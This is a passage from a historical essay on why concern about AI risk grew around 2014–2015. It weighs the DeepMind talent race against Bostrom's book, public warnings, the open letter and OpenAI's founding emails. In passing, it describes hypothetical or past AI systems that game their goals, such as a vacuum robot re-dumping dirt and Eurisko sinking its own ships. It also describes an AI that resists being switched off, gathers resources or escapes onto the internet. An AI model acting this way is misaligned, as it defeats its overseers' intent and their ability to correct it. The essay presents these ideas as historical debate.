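The mild wording also makes the signatures weak evidence of fear. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all played down the risk, and they could sign without changing their minds. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that CNET and the BBC had reported the letter as a prophecy of doom, when even its most ominous passage was "not ominous at all". The letter does show a real change, in that leading researchers now considered safety a respectable subject for research. It cites as a forerunner a panel held in 2008 and 2009 by the main American association of AI researchers, but Russell had told GiveWell that the panel mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to worry about.

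The research agenda first covers jobs, liability for accidents, autonomous weapons and privacy. It lists Stanford's then-new One Hundred Year Study of AI among projects on law and ethics, and its long-term section notes that the study also covers loss of control of AI systems. Russell and colleagues divide the technical work into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure that the specification matches what people want. Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system, and control means being able to correct it once it is running.

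"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a failure of validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can meet this goal by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, so the designer should have asked for a clean floor instead.

Russell and colleagues compare preparing for AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks to buying home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance without expecting their houses to burn down. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the average loss is $300 a year, and a sensible owner might pay that much or more for insurance. Russell and colleagues argue that a modest amount of research is similarly justified if the chance of building such an AI is more than negligible, and that few people could be very confident it isn't.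 They recall that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

The story about Rutherford shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but AI researchers have a longer record of predicting too much progress. Although nobody had figures for AI comparable to insurers' figures on house fires, the insurance argument still justifies spending small sums on research. It also makes the talent race almost irrelevant, because a reader who raised her estimate of the risk from 1% to 1.5% after hearing about DeepMind would already have had good reason to pay for the research at 1%. She would have had the same reason in 1995, so the argument can't explain the timing of the letter either.

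Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a technical explanation for the timing under the heading "Why now?" Deep learning and other statistical methods had brought rapid improvement in areas where progress had been very slow, such as image and speech recognition, and effects on society that had seemed far away now looked pressing. He thought human-level AI was still decades away at least. He didn't mention the purchase of DeepMind, though he must have known about it, since Tallinn, one of his centre's founders, had been an investor in the company.

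### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Bostrom's argument owed little to recent events. One of the most vivid examples in Khatchadourian's account of the book is Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. After playing ten thousand matches, it entered a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and easily beat its human opponents. They had the rules changed, but the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships.

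In his book, Bostrom essentially asked what a far more capable program would do if it pursued a goal just as single-mindedly. Even with a harmless goal, it might gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, because both would help it succeed. Bostrom feared that learning to control such a machine would take longer than learning to build one. He also doubted that people would get much warning, because the step from a village idiot's brain to a genius's might be tiny in engineering terms. Research could therefore advance slowly for decades without alarming anyone until superintelligence was one step away. Anyone who accepts this argument has reason to worry even without a dramatic event such as a bidding war.

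Hawking used a similar argument on the BBC. According to The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, the interview touched on new software that helped him communicate by predicting his next words. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply by an AI expert, reports that he gave his warning when asked how far engineers had come towards creating AI. Hawking answered that once people had developed AI, it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. He did not mention DeepMind or deep learning, although the question was about progress.

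Musk gave a different reason almost every time he spoke. In June 2014 he observed that the scientists in the *Terminator* films had not expected to build a killing machine, as Bednar summarised for the website redOrbit. In August he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and recommended Bostrom's book. By late October he was comparing AI to a demon, as Fortune reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). Business Insider's *Elon Musk* quotes an interview in which he imagined a machine concluding that the way to get rid of spam was to get rid of humans. He added that moving to another planet might not help, because the danger could follow.

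In a much more specific comment on Edge, he wrote that progress was incredibly fast and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He warned that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He said the leading AI companies recognised the danger and believed they could keep digital superintelligences from escaping onto the internet, but he was not sure they were right.

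This is the only one of the eleven statements that points to a company at the centre of the race. But Musk was writing about what people close to DeepMind could see, and he did not mention what Google had paid for it. He had invested in the company before Google bought it, so he could have learned the same things even if Google had never made an offer. His comment fits private contact with researchers, one of the rival causes, at least as well as it fits the race. Most readers also could not check what he said. On the forum that preserved the comment, one person asked why Musk would have any exposure to DeepMind, and only then learned that he was an investor. Another suspected a hoax because "10 years at most" seemed far too confident for Musk.

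The comment was genuine, but Musk hadn't meant to publish it. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* attributed its appearance on Edge to a misunderstanding about whether it was private. It spread anyway, and International Business Times repeated his forecast in the headline *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

The accident is a reminder that people choose their public reasons to persuade, and a film or a famous book is easier to explain than a start-up with a one-page website. The two least guarded statements give different reasons. Musk named DeepMind when he thought he was writing privately. Russell had little reason to choose his words for a mass audience when he talked to GiveWell a month after the purchase, and he spoke of incentives and progress in general. GiveWell wrote up only his major points, so he may have mentioned DeepMind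 in passing.

### Lanier and the Edge exchange

Musk and Russell were responding to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). News reports about Musk's and Hawking's warnings had prompted Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, to speak. He thought the warnings and the industry's promises had the same origin. He argued that for decades the richest and most influential subculture in technology had taught that computers would inevitably become smarter than people and take over. In his view, some people welcomed this and others were horrified, but both groups had accepted the story.

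Lanier had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought to get into face recognition, and he considered such work wonderful. He objected to what he called a mythology around the technology, which he compared to religion, with superintelligence as the god and the end of human control as the end of days. He thought its exaggerated promises led every few years to disappointment, lost funding and ruined careers, and that it hid the people who made AI work. A translation program depended on examples from millions of human translators, who had to keep supplying new ones as the language changed, but companies presented the program as a mind of its own and didn't pay the translators. Lanier compared this to priests telling labourers that a pyramid is for the god when it is really for the priests.

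If Lanier was right, DeepMind's price was even weaker evidence than the commercial motives suggest. A buyer who paid hundreds of millions of dollars because he had grown up with the myth would have shown outsiders only how strongly he believed it. Page, who had talked in 2007 about building AI on a large scale, fits this description fairly well. But the myth can't explain the timing by itself. Lanier described it as decades old, and John Brockman, the editor of Edge, noted in his introduction that the computer scientist Bill Joy had published a well-known warning about robotics in 2000. Something else must have made the subject catch on in 2014, and Brockman pointed to Bostrom's book.

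Lanier also argued that fear of AI distracted people from more concrete dangers. If somebody invented a cheap, 3D-printed drone that could kill, he thought, it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent it out, so society should worry about the drones. Besides, no program was yet good enough to run such an attack by itself. This argument is convincing when a machine does something that people could have done anyway, but much less so when a machine can invent plans and weapons that no person would have thought of.

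Russell's reply had nothing to do with machines that wake up or turn evil. He was worried about machines that were very good at making decisions. The goal that people gave such a machine might not match what they really valued, and almost any goal would give it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. He put part of this mathematically. If a goal depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extremes. Imagine a machine that divides ten units of water between crops, c, and a river, r, and is told only to maximise the harvest, which grows with c:

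$$\max c \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + r = 10,\; r \ge 0$$

The answer is c = 10 and r = 0. This result involves no hostility to the river. Any water left there would reduce the supply to the crops, and nobody included the river in the machine's goal.

Lanier had described the fear of AI as a reaction to a subculture's fantasy. Russell answered that making machines better at decisions, whatever their goals, had always been the ordinary aim of AI research, and that the field was now spending billions of dollars a year on it. He added that commercial investment was outstripping academic research, and that senior researchers were both more hopeful and more worried than a few years before. He wanted the field to change its aim and treat matching a machine's goals to human values as part of building the machine, much as containment is part of research on nuclear fusion. He did not want governments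 to regulate basic research.

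## Why founders and donors acted: letters, memos and later testimony

Musk was worried about AI before outsiders could have noticed a talent race. According to *The control key*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of him, he met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory, where Musk explained that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness in the event of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because superintelligent machines might decide to get rid of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right. He promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

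Metz and colleagues tell nearly the same story. In their account, Hassabis had already won over Thiel, whose investment fund organised the conference, and was working his way into Musk's circle. Hassabis answered that the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk later made the same point in an interview.

This story is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that the race was the main cause of elite concern. Musk was probably the best-known businessman to warn about AI in 2014, and he had picked up the worry from the founder of a start-up looking for backers. Hinton's auction was held in secret in December 2012, so it almost certainly played no part.

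The anecdote makes Hassabis look responsible and Musk quick to see a danger, and both men were recalling it about a decade later. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said he had worried about AI since childhood, which is hard to reconcile with the report that Hassabis's warning was new to him. In both accounts, though, his concern began before the race became public. The investment is only moderate evidence of fear, because the shares could also make money, as they eventually did.

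### Musk tries to keep DeepMind from Google

A few weeks after the conversation with Hassabis, Musk described DeepMind to Page, a close friend he often stayed with. This fits Mallaby's report that Musk boasted to Page about his stake in the company. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" during their late-night talks, and that Page dismissed them.

At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to put together a rival bid, and he urged Hassabis not to sell. According to Isaacson, as repeated in Thier's *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (2023), Musk told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

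A year earlier Musk had feared what machines might do. Now he also feared a particular person owning them, and he was willing to spend money and lose a friend's goodwill to stop him. This is what we would expect under the third version of the claim, which holds that the race changed what people feared and did but not whether they believed in the danger. Musk's public warnings began in June 2014, five months after the sale and about two years after his talk with Hassabis. The sale may have prompted him to speak out, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

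### Two dates for the quarrel with Page

Isaacson describes a fierce argument between Musk and Page at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, AI might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

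Metz and colleagues also place the same insult at a birthday party in Napa Valley, but date it to July 2015. Page and Musk sat by a fire pit after dinner while some other guests gathered to listen. Page predicted that people would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed.

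Musk and Page argued about AI so often that both accounts could be right, but it seems more likely that one of them has the wrong year. The later date has somewhat better support, because the New York Times reporters interviewed two people who attended the 2015 party and could say which birthday it was. Musk and Page also seem to have stayed friends after 2013. Thier recalls that Page said in a 2014 interview that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity.

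The year matters because Musk bases his account of OpenAI's founding on the insult. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called this an oft-told story. The insult may have hardened his resolve, but neither possible date makes it a convincing sole cause. If the quarrel took place in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to the plan for the laboratory in an email on 24 June. If it took place in 2013, he waited two years to act on it.

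The accounts also differ about what ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page fell out over human extinction and stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that they fell out because he recruited Sutskever from Google, and that Page refused to speak to him again.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

The best evidence about why people founded OpenAI comes from emails written long before anyone sued. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like people at a successful start-up. He thought they could get many of the top 50 or so people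 to work on it. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails released through the lawsuit and in OpenAI's blog posts.

In this message, Altman took the reasons for stopping AI for granted and moved straight on to who should build it. He saw a reason to act in Google's lead. His plan relied on there being so few experts that a rival could catch up by hiring most of them.

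In June he proposed that the laboratory build "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology in hard cases: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered this message with "Agree on all."

*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a running list of trial exhibits by Hayden Field of The Verge, describes later emails. In October Altman was still hoping to get money from Gates but expected none from Zuckerberg, who had his own laboratory. In November Musk suggested calling their laboratory Freemind, to convey "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He was ready to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla because, if he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human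 existence, "action should follow belief".

That email shows both parts of Musk's motive. He already believed AI was dangerous, and Google's ownership of DeepMind determined what he did about it. In April 2016 an assistant asked how he wanted to respond to Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote back that no one company or person should control AI's power, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He didn't mention Page's insult. He was drafting a reply for a journalist, so he would have been careful about what he said, but he had no legal case to win.

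By then Musk was also afraid of Hassabis, who had first warned him about AI. In September 2017 Brockman, who had helped found OpenAI, and Sutskever reminded Musk that he was worried Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared this worry and therefore objected to a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Everyone in the dispute already believed AGI would be powerful, and they were fighting over who would control it.

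### The new laboratory joins the bidding

Musk had mixed warnings about AI with recruiting before. In November 2014 Zuckerberg invited him to dinner with LeCun and others from Facebook, who tried to talk him out of his fears. LeCun recalled Musk saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous" (Metz 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

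OpenAI's founders made their plans with the big companies' spending in mind. When Brockman sent Musk a draft announcement in November 2015, Musk objected to the figure of $100 million. He wrote that they needed a much bigger number to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. In December he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent.

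On 11 December, hours before the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He wrote that DeepMind had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the conference where Hinton had sold his company three years earlier. He asked Musk if he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding researchers had accepted offers of $175,000. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each one's pay by $100,000, or 57%, and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

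In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what competitors were paying. The table adds the figure Sutskever gave in court. *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) and *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (WIRED) both report that figure.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million, Google | Offer, from testimony in 2026 |
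| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million, Facebook | Spoken offer, from Brockman's email |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, Facebook, much of it in shares | Current pay, from Brockman's email |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, Google, mostly in shares | Current pay, from Brockman's email |
| John Schulman | $250,000, DeepMind | Offer, from Brockman's email |

These figures are much better evidence than the quarterback comparisons that reporters repeated in 2014, although Brockman had presumably heard some of them from candidates who had a reason to quote high numbers. They also vary widely. Schulman thought he could easily have pushed DeepMind up to $300,000, which was only a little above the $275,000 that OpenAI was paying its founding team. His case doesn't support the claim that DeepMind made massive offers to everyone.

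Sutskever gave up far more. According to Isaacson's book, as Thier relays it, OpenAI paid him $1.9 million and a large starting bonus, so he gave up roughly $4 million a year, not counting the bonus. His choice is what economists call a costly signal, because someone indifferent to OpenAI would have taken Google's money. But we can't tell from it whether he feared what Google might do with AGI or simply wanted to help run a new laboratory. His shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion by 2026, but he could hardly have counted on that when he joined a nonprofit.

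Musk's fear of DeepMind then pushed pay offers higher still. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind probably had a more than 10% chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years. When Brockman asked whether to hold firm on pay, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won.

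The need to recruit also affected OpenAI's promise to spread AI widely, which its founders presented as a safeguard against control by a single company. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the court papers leave out, warned Musk that giving the technology away might make the world less safe. Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still right for now, and possibly for some years, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." Someone worried about unsafe AI might reasonably have found this exchange more troubling than the price of DeepMind, since it suggests that even the laboratory founded to make AI safer shaped its policies around the competition for staff.

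### What the court decided

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury found only that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims on that ground. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors did not rule on the accusations themselves and that Musk announced an appeal. The verdict is therefore not evidence of why anyone founded OpenAI.

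In court, Musk presented the race for AI talent as a major reason for founding OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering, "An open-source nonprofit." In a 2023 interview, he had said that Google and DeepMind had about three-quarters of the world's AI talent. Norvig had given a vague range for Google's share in 2013, and even its upper end was only half. Google may have hired many more by 2015, but Musk's figure looks like a guess that grew as he repeated it.

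Both sides gained by stressing the rivalry with Google. Musk needed to show that OpenAI began as a selfless alternative to a profit-seeking company, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with DeepMind. Each side therefore had a reason to produce emails about Google and little reason to look for ones about Bostrom's arguments or a new technical paper. The emails are probably genuine, since OpenAI has published some of them with the same wording, including Altman's plan of 20 November 2015. But the selection may exaggerate how much Google concerned the founders.

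Musk's opponents offered less flattering motives. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports the view of OpenAI's lawyers that he wanted to control the company for himself. Musk admitted that he initially sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but said new investors would have diluted his control. Altman attributed Musk's later hostility to jealousy, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A participant in the forum discussion of the emails suspected that a man like Musk would have found some reason to build AGI himself even without the story about Page. Wanting control is compatible with fearing Google's control, since someone who thinks AGI will decide the future has a strong reason to want to be in charge of it.

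Musk's memory of how much he gave OpenAI is also unreliable. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* compares the original pledge of up to $1 billion with his 2023 statement that he had given $100 million. An exhibit that Field lists shows his money manager withholding the usual quarterly donation of $5 million in August 2017. If Musk had paid that amount every quarter since the launch, he would have given about $35 million by then, plus the rent he paid on an office building. This is a good reason to trust his 2015 emails over his 2026 testimony where they disagree.

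### Musk's gift and the reasons of other donors

Early in 2015, before Altman wrote to him about Google, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The stated purpose was "a global research program aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity", with no mention of Google, hiring or the price of researchers. The institute received more than 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. The gift is better evidence than his DeepMind shares that Musk believed in the danger, because it couldn't earn him a profit, though he could easily afford it. Paying for academic research also seems unlikely to have loosened Google's hold on AI. A year after the sale of DeepMind, he was acting on the old worry about machines that nobody can control.

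The donors who explained their reasons most fully in writing had come to the subject even earlier. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) is a review by GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project, which looked for causes that large donors might support. GiveWell thought AI risk was worth investigating because the stakes were high and few philanthropists were paying attention. It already knew the arguments, and its listed sources include 2011 conversations with Tallinn and with the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit devoted to AI risk. It first asked why mainstream computer scientists had said so little about those arguments. It paused the investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, sent people to the conference, and resumed after the open letter came out.

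GiveWell spent most of the review working through Bostrom's arguments and listing doubts, such as whether advanced AI would pursue goals of its own. It had looked for good arguments against preparing for the danger but was largely unconvinced by those it found. It considered the Edge discussion that Lanier started representative of them.

GiveWell put technical progress second. It noted that many researchers saw substantial recent advances in machine learning, and it cited a survey in which many of them gave a 10% chance that machines would match people in most professions within ten years. The review mentions company investment only in a footnote, which quotes the open letter's passage about the "virtuous cycle" of profit and research. It does not mention that Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

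The open letter mattered more to GiveWell than any acquisition. If the signatories really supported research on losing control of AI, GiveWell saw a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, GiveWell was still concerned, because the people best placed to examine the problem were ignoring it. This reasoning holds up only if some other response, such as a careful public rebuttal by leading researchers, would have reassured GiveWell. Otherwise, it would have worried whatever the experts did. GiveWell had looked for such a rebuttal and hadn't found a convincing one.

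Google's spending could still have affected GiveWell's staff without being mentioned in the review. But the 2011 conversations took place before the race began. According to GiveWell, the changes by 2015 were that well-known researchers had signed a letter and that there was now work to fund. The race could have helped indirectly if it made those researchers more willing to attend the conference or sign, but the review contains no evidence of that.

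The motives of the other people Altman hoped to involve are harder to judge. His emails show that he wanted Gates for his money and Moskovitz and Omidyar for their judgement, but not what any of the three thought about Google or AI.

### Researchers who were already worried

One AI researcher who was worried about the risk in these years recalls choosing the field to take part in the growth of deep learning after the ImageNet result. The researcher credits Russell, Bostrom's book, and the warnings of Hawking and Musk with drawing attention to the danger. In this account, the concern gained more legitimacy in 2016 from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference. The researcher does not mention the purchases of Hinton's company and DeepMind.

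Colleagues' attitudes also changed less than the word "legitimacy" suggests. When the researcher told strangers at conferences that the work was about stopping AI from killing everyone, they no longer laughed, but most weren't interested either. They would say that was cool and then describe their own projects. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, told Metz that people could now discuss the risks without seeming "lost in science fiction".

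These are an insider's memories, so they are weak evidence about founders and donors. But the same list of things that gave AI risk legitimacy in 2016 includes OpenAI, the new nonprofit Musk had helped to start. If Altman and Musk meant what they wrote to each other in 2015, fear of Google's lead was a major reason for founding it. The race may therefore have made AI risk more respectable among researchers who never thought about the price of DeepMind.

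## News coverage and the order of events

Newspapers began to write much more about AI in late 2009, about three years before companies bid for Hinton's firm at Lake Tahoe, so the talent race can't have started the rise in coverage, although it may have sped it up. It is harder to tell whether the race also drew attention to AI risk, because most counts of coverage are yearly and most of the possible causes occurred in 2014.

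### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected every New York Times article published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, rated how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed from a list. One concern on the list was losing control of powerful AI systems, which is close to what Hawking and Musk warned about.

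The share of articles that mentioned AI reached a low in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both became much more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control also grew to more than three times its level in the 1980s.

Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the 2009 rise unclear. They note that it followed a revival of neural networks in research on language and perception, and a front-page story about the 2008–2009 panel of AI researchers that the open letter later cited. Horvitz had a personal reason to remember the story because he had co-chaired the panel. They also quote a 2009 article, apparently the same one, that described computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human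 control. Readers of a leading newspaper could therefore have read about this worry, attributed to respectable scientists, three years before the ImageNet result.

These data can't show how the purchase of DeepMind affected coverage. The figure for 2014 covers the purchase, Bostrom's book, the film *Transcendence* and most of the famous warnings, so a jump in that year could have come from any of them. The counts are also very small, with only 231 mentions of losing control of AI found by the workers in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. If the newspaper would normally have printed 15 in a year, chance could easily have made it 11 or 19, so a few extra articles about DeepMind would not have stood out.

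Fast and Horvitz probably counted some of the 231 paragraphs by mistake, because they included a paragraph if even one of the three workers ticked the concern. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express the concern. Requiring two workers to tick it removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

They also looked for the trend on Reddit. They trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a check of 100 posts, it labelled about 80% correctly. The share of these posts that mentioned loss of control followed the newspaper's trend, so the newspaper's editorial choices alone don't explain the trend. But Reddit users often discuss the news, and some may have been reacting to the same stories.

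### Other newspapers, web searches and company records

Researchers have done few comparable counts. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) criticizes studies of news coverage for not engaging with AI's risks.

The other newspaper studies give only rough dates. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises several of them. Nguyen and Hekman, who studied the New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, found that AI quickly became ubiquitous in the mid-2010s and that coverage grew more critical. That date fits the race, the warnings and the technical progress equally well. Chuan, Tsai and Cho found that business and technology were the main subjects of AI stories in five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Garvey and Maskal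 found that most coverage from 1956 to 2018 was positive, which is compatible with a growing minority of critical articles.

A few reporters also have a large effect on these counts. A publication's coverage of AI can rise because one energetic reporter takes an interest in it. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Cade Metz, who is also the main historian of the Lake Tahoe auction, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in Nguyen and Hekman's 11-year sample.

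Web searches give better dates for the rise in public interest. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, part of a yearly collection of statistics about the field, uses monthly figures for Google searches in the United States. Searches for both "machine learning" and "deep learning" rise sharply in 2013, before outsiders knew that Google would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind. The report connects the rise in "machine learning" searches to technical advances such as the 2012 ImageNet result. This is modest evidence that technical progress could attract public interest without a widely reported purchase price.

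But searches for "data science" took off at the same time, so many of these people may have wanted a useful skill. AI Index (2018) found that introductory machine-learning courses at several leading American universities had five times as many students in 2017 as in 2012. None of the search terms in the 2019 report are about danger. The figures come from Google Trends, which combines anonymous searches, as the OECD's note *Google Trends Data* explains. Nobody can therefore use them to see what founders or donors were looking up.

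Company executives and legislators began to talk about AI later. In the AI Index figures for 2018, mentions of AI in calls with investors rose in 2015 among information-technology companies and in 2016 in most other industries. Members of the American, British and Canadian legislatures rarely mentioned AI or machine learning before 2016. These counts cover AI in general, and politicians may stay quiet about a subject for many reasons. Still, for about two years after the sale of DeepMind in January 2014, most politicians gave no sign in public debate that its price had impressed them.

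More recent figures give an example of a large effect. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted Wall Street Journal articles that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Their share was low before 2016, then rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.7% in 2025, increasing particularly sharply after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports mentioning AI risk tripled from 9.8% to 30.4% in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT. A single event can therefore have an effect large enough to see in yearly data, though in annual reports the effect took more than a year to appear.

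No count shows a comparable jump in worry when Google bought DeepMind. The purchase therefore probably did not change what the general business press wrote about AI's dangers, but it could still have changed the minds of a few dozen founders and donors. Both 2026 studies also use "risk" far more broadly than Hawking did. Shen sorted the articles by type of risk and got usable daily series for privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm, but not for the safety and failures of AI systems.

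### How the danger became popular

The best evidence of when the public became interested in AI risk comes from Twitter. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) studied tweets from 2007 to 2018. They found that the risks people associated with AI were mostly threats to human existence, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. That quarter began more than eight months after the DeepMind purchase and included Musk's comparison of AI to a demon in October and Hawking's BBC interview in December. Neri and Cozman attribute the change to public statements by experts, since there had been no AI disaster to cause it.

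This is fairly strong evidence that the purchase did not, by itself, make AI risk a popular subject on Twitter. It is much weaker evidence about why the speakers spoke out. Neri and Cozman contrast experts' statements with disasters, not with company deals, and the pattern of tweets would be the same if the purchase had persuaded Musk to speak in October. Musk was already worried in 2012, however, so at most the purchase could have led him to speak out more.

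Contemporary coverage also linked the attention to the people who spoke out. A December 2014 World Economic Forum article traced the media buzz to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book. It then cited a survey in which leading AI scientists strongly expected machines to match people in most professions this century, though they found it very hard to predict when. If people had been treating companies' spending as a sign of how close such machines were, it would have been an obvious thing to mention there.

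Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, follows warnings about AI by famous scientists and entrepreneurs from 2014 to 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos doubts that these speakers were experts on the subject, since they had earned their authority in other fields, and finds that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. Galanos's later thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), draws on interviews with 25 specialists in Britain and reaches a similar conclusion about who shaped public opinion and policy.

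This fits the idea of an information cascade but understates the role of Russell, an AI specialist who contributed to several of the warnings. Galanos's chronology begins in 2014, so it also can't show whether the warnings were more common than before the race.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear upturn only from about 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers. Her account of those begins with a television series in 2007, then skips to the Cambridge centre in 2012 and the article by Hawking and his colleagues in 2014, without mentioning Google's purchase of DeepMind.

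Her choice of phrase strongly affects this result. "Existential risk" is part of the Cambridge centre's name, so her search was bound to find stories about the centre. The same search would miss a report that Hawking feared the end of the human race unless the journalist used the phrase. This may be why the upturn she found comes more than two years after the one on Twitter.

### A chronology, October 2012 to December 2015

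The table lists the deals alongside the other possible causes. Many of its dates for books, warnings and conferences come from *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Period | Deals and laboratories | Technical results | Publications | Films | Warnings and related events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2012 | Secret auction of Hinton's company (December) | Deep network wins ImageNet | – | – | Plan for the Cambridge centre (November) |
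| Jan–Jun 2013 | Google's purchase of Hinton's company made public (12 March) | – | – | – | – |
| Jul–Sep 2013 | News of Facebook's AI team (September) | – | – | – | Cambridge centre launches (July) |
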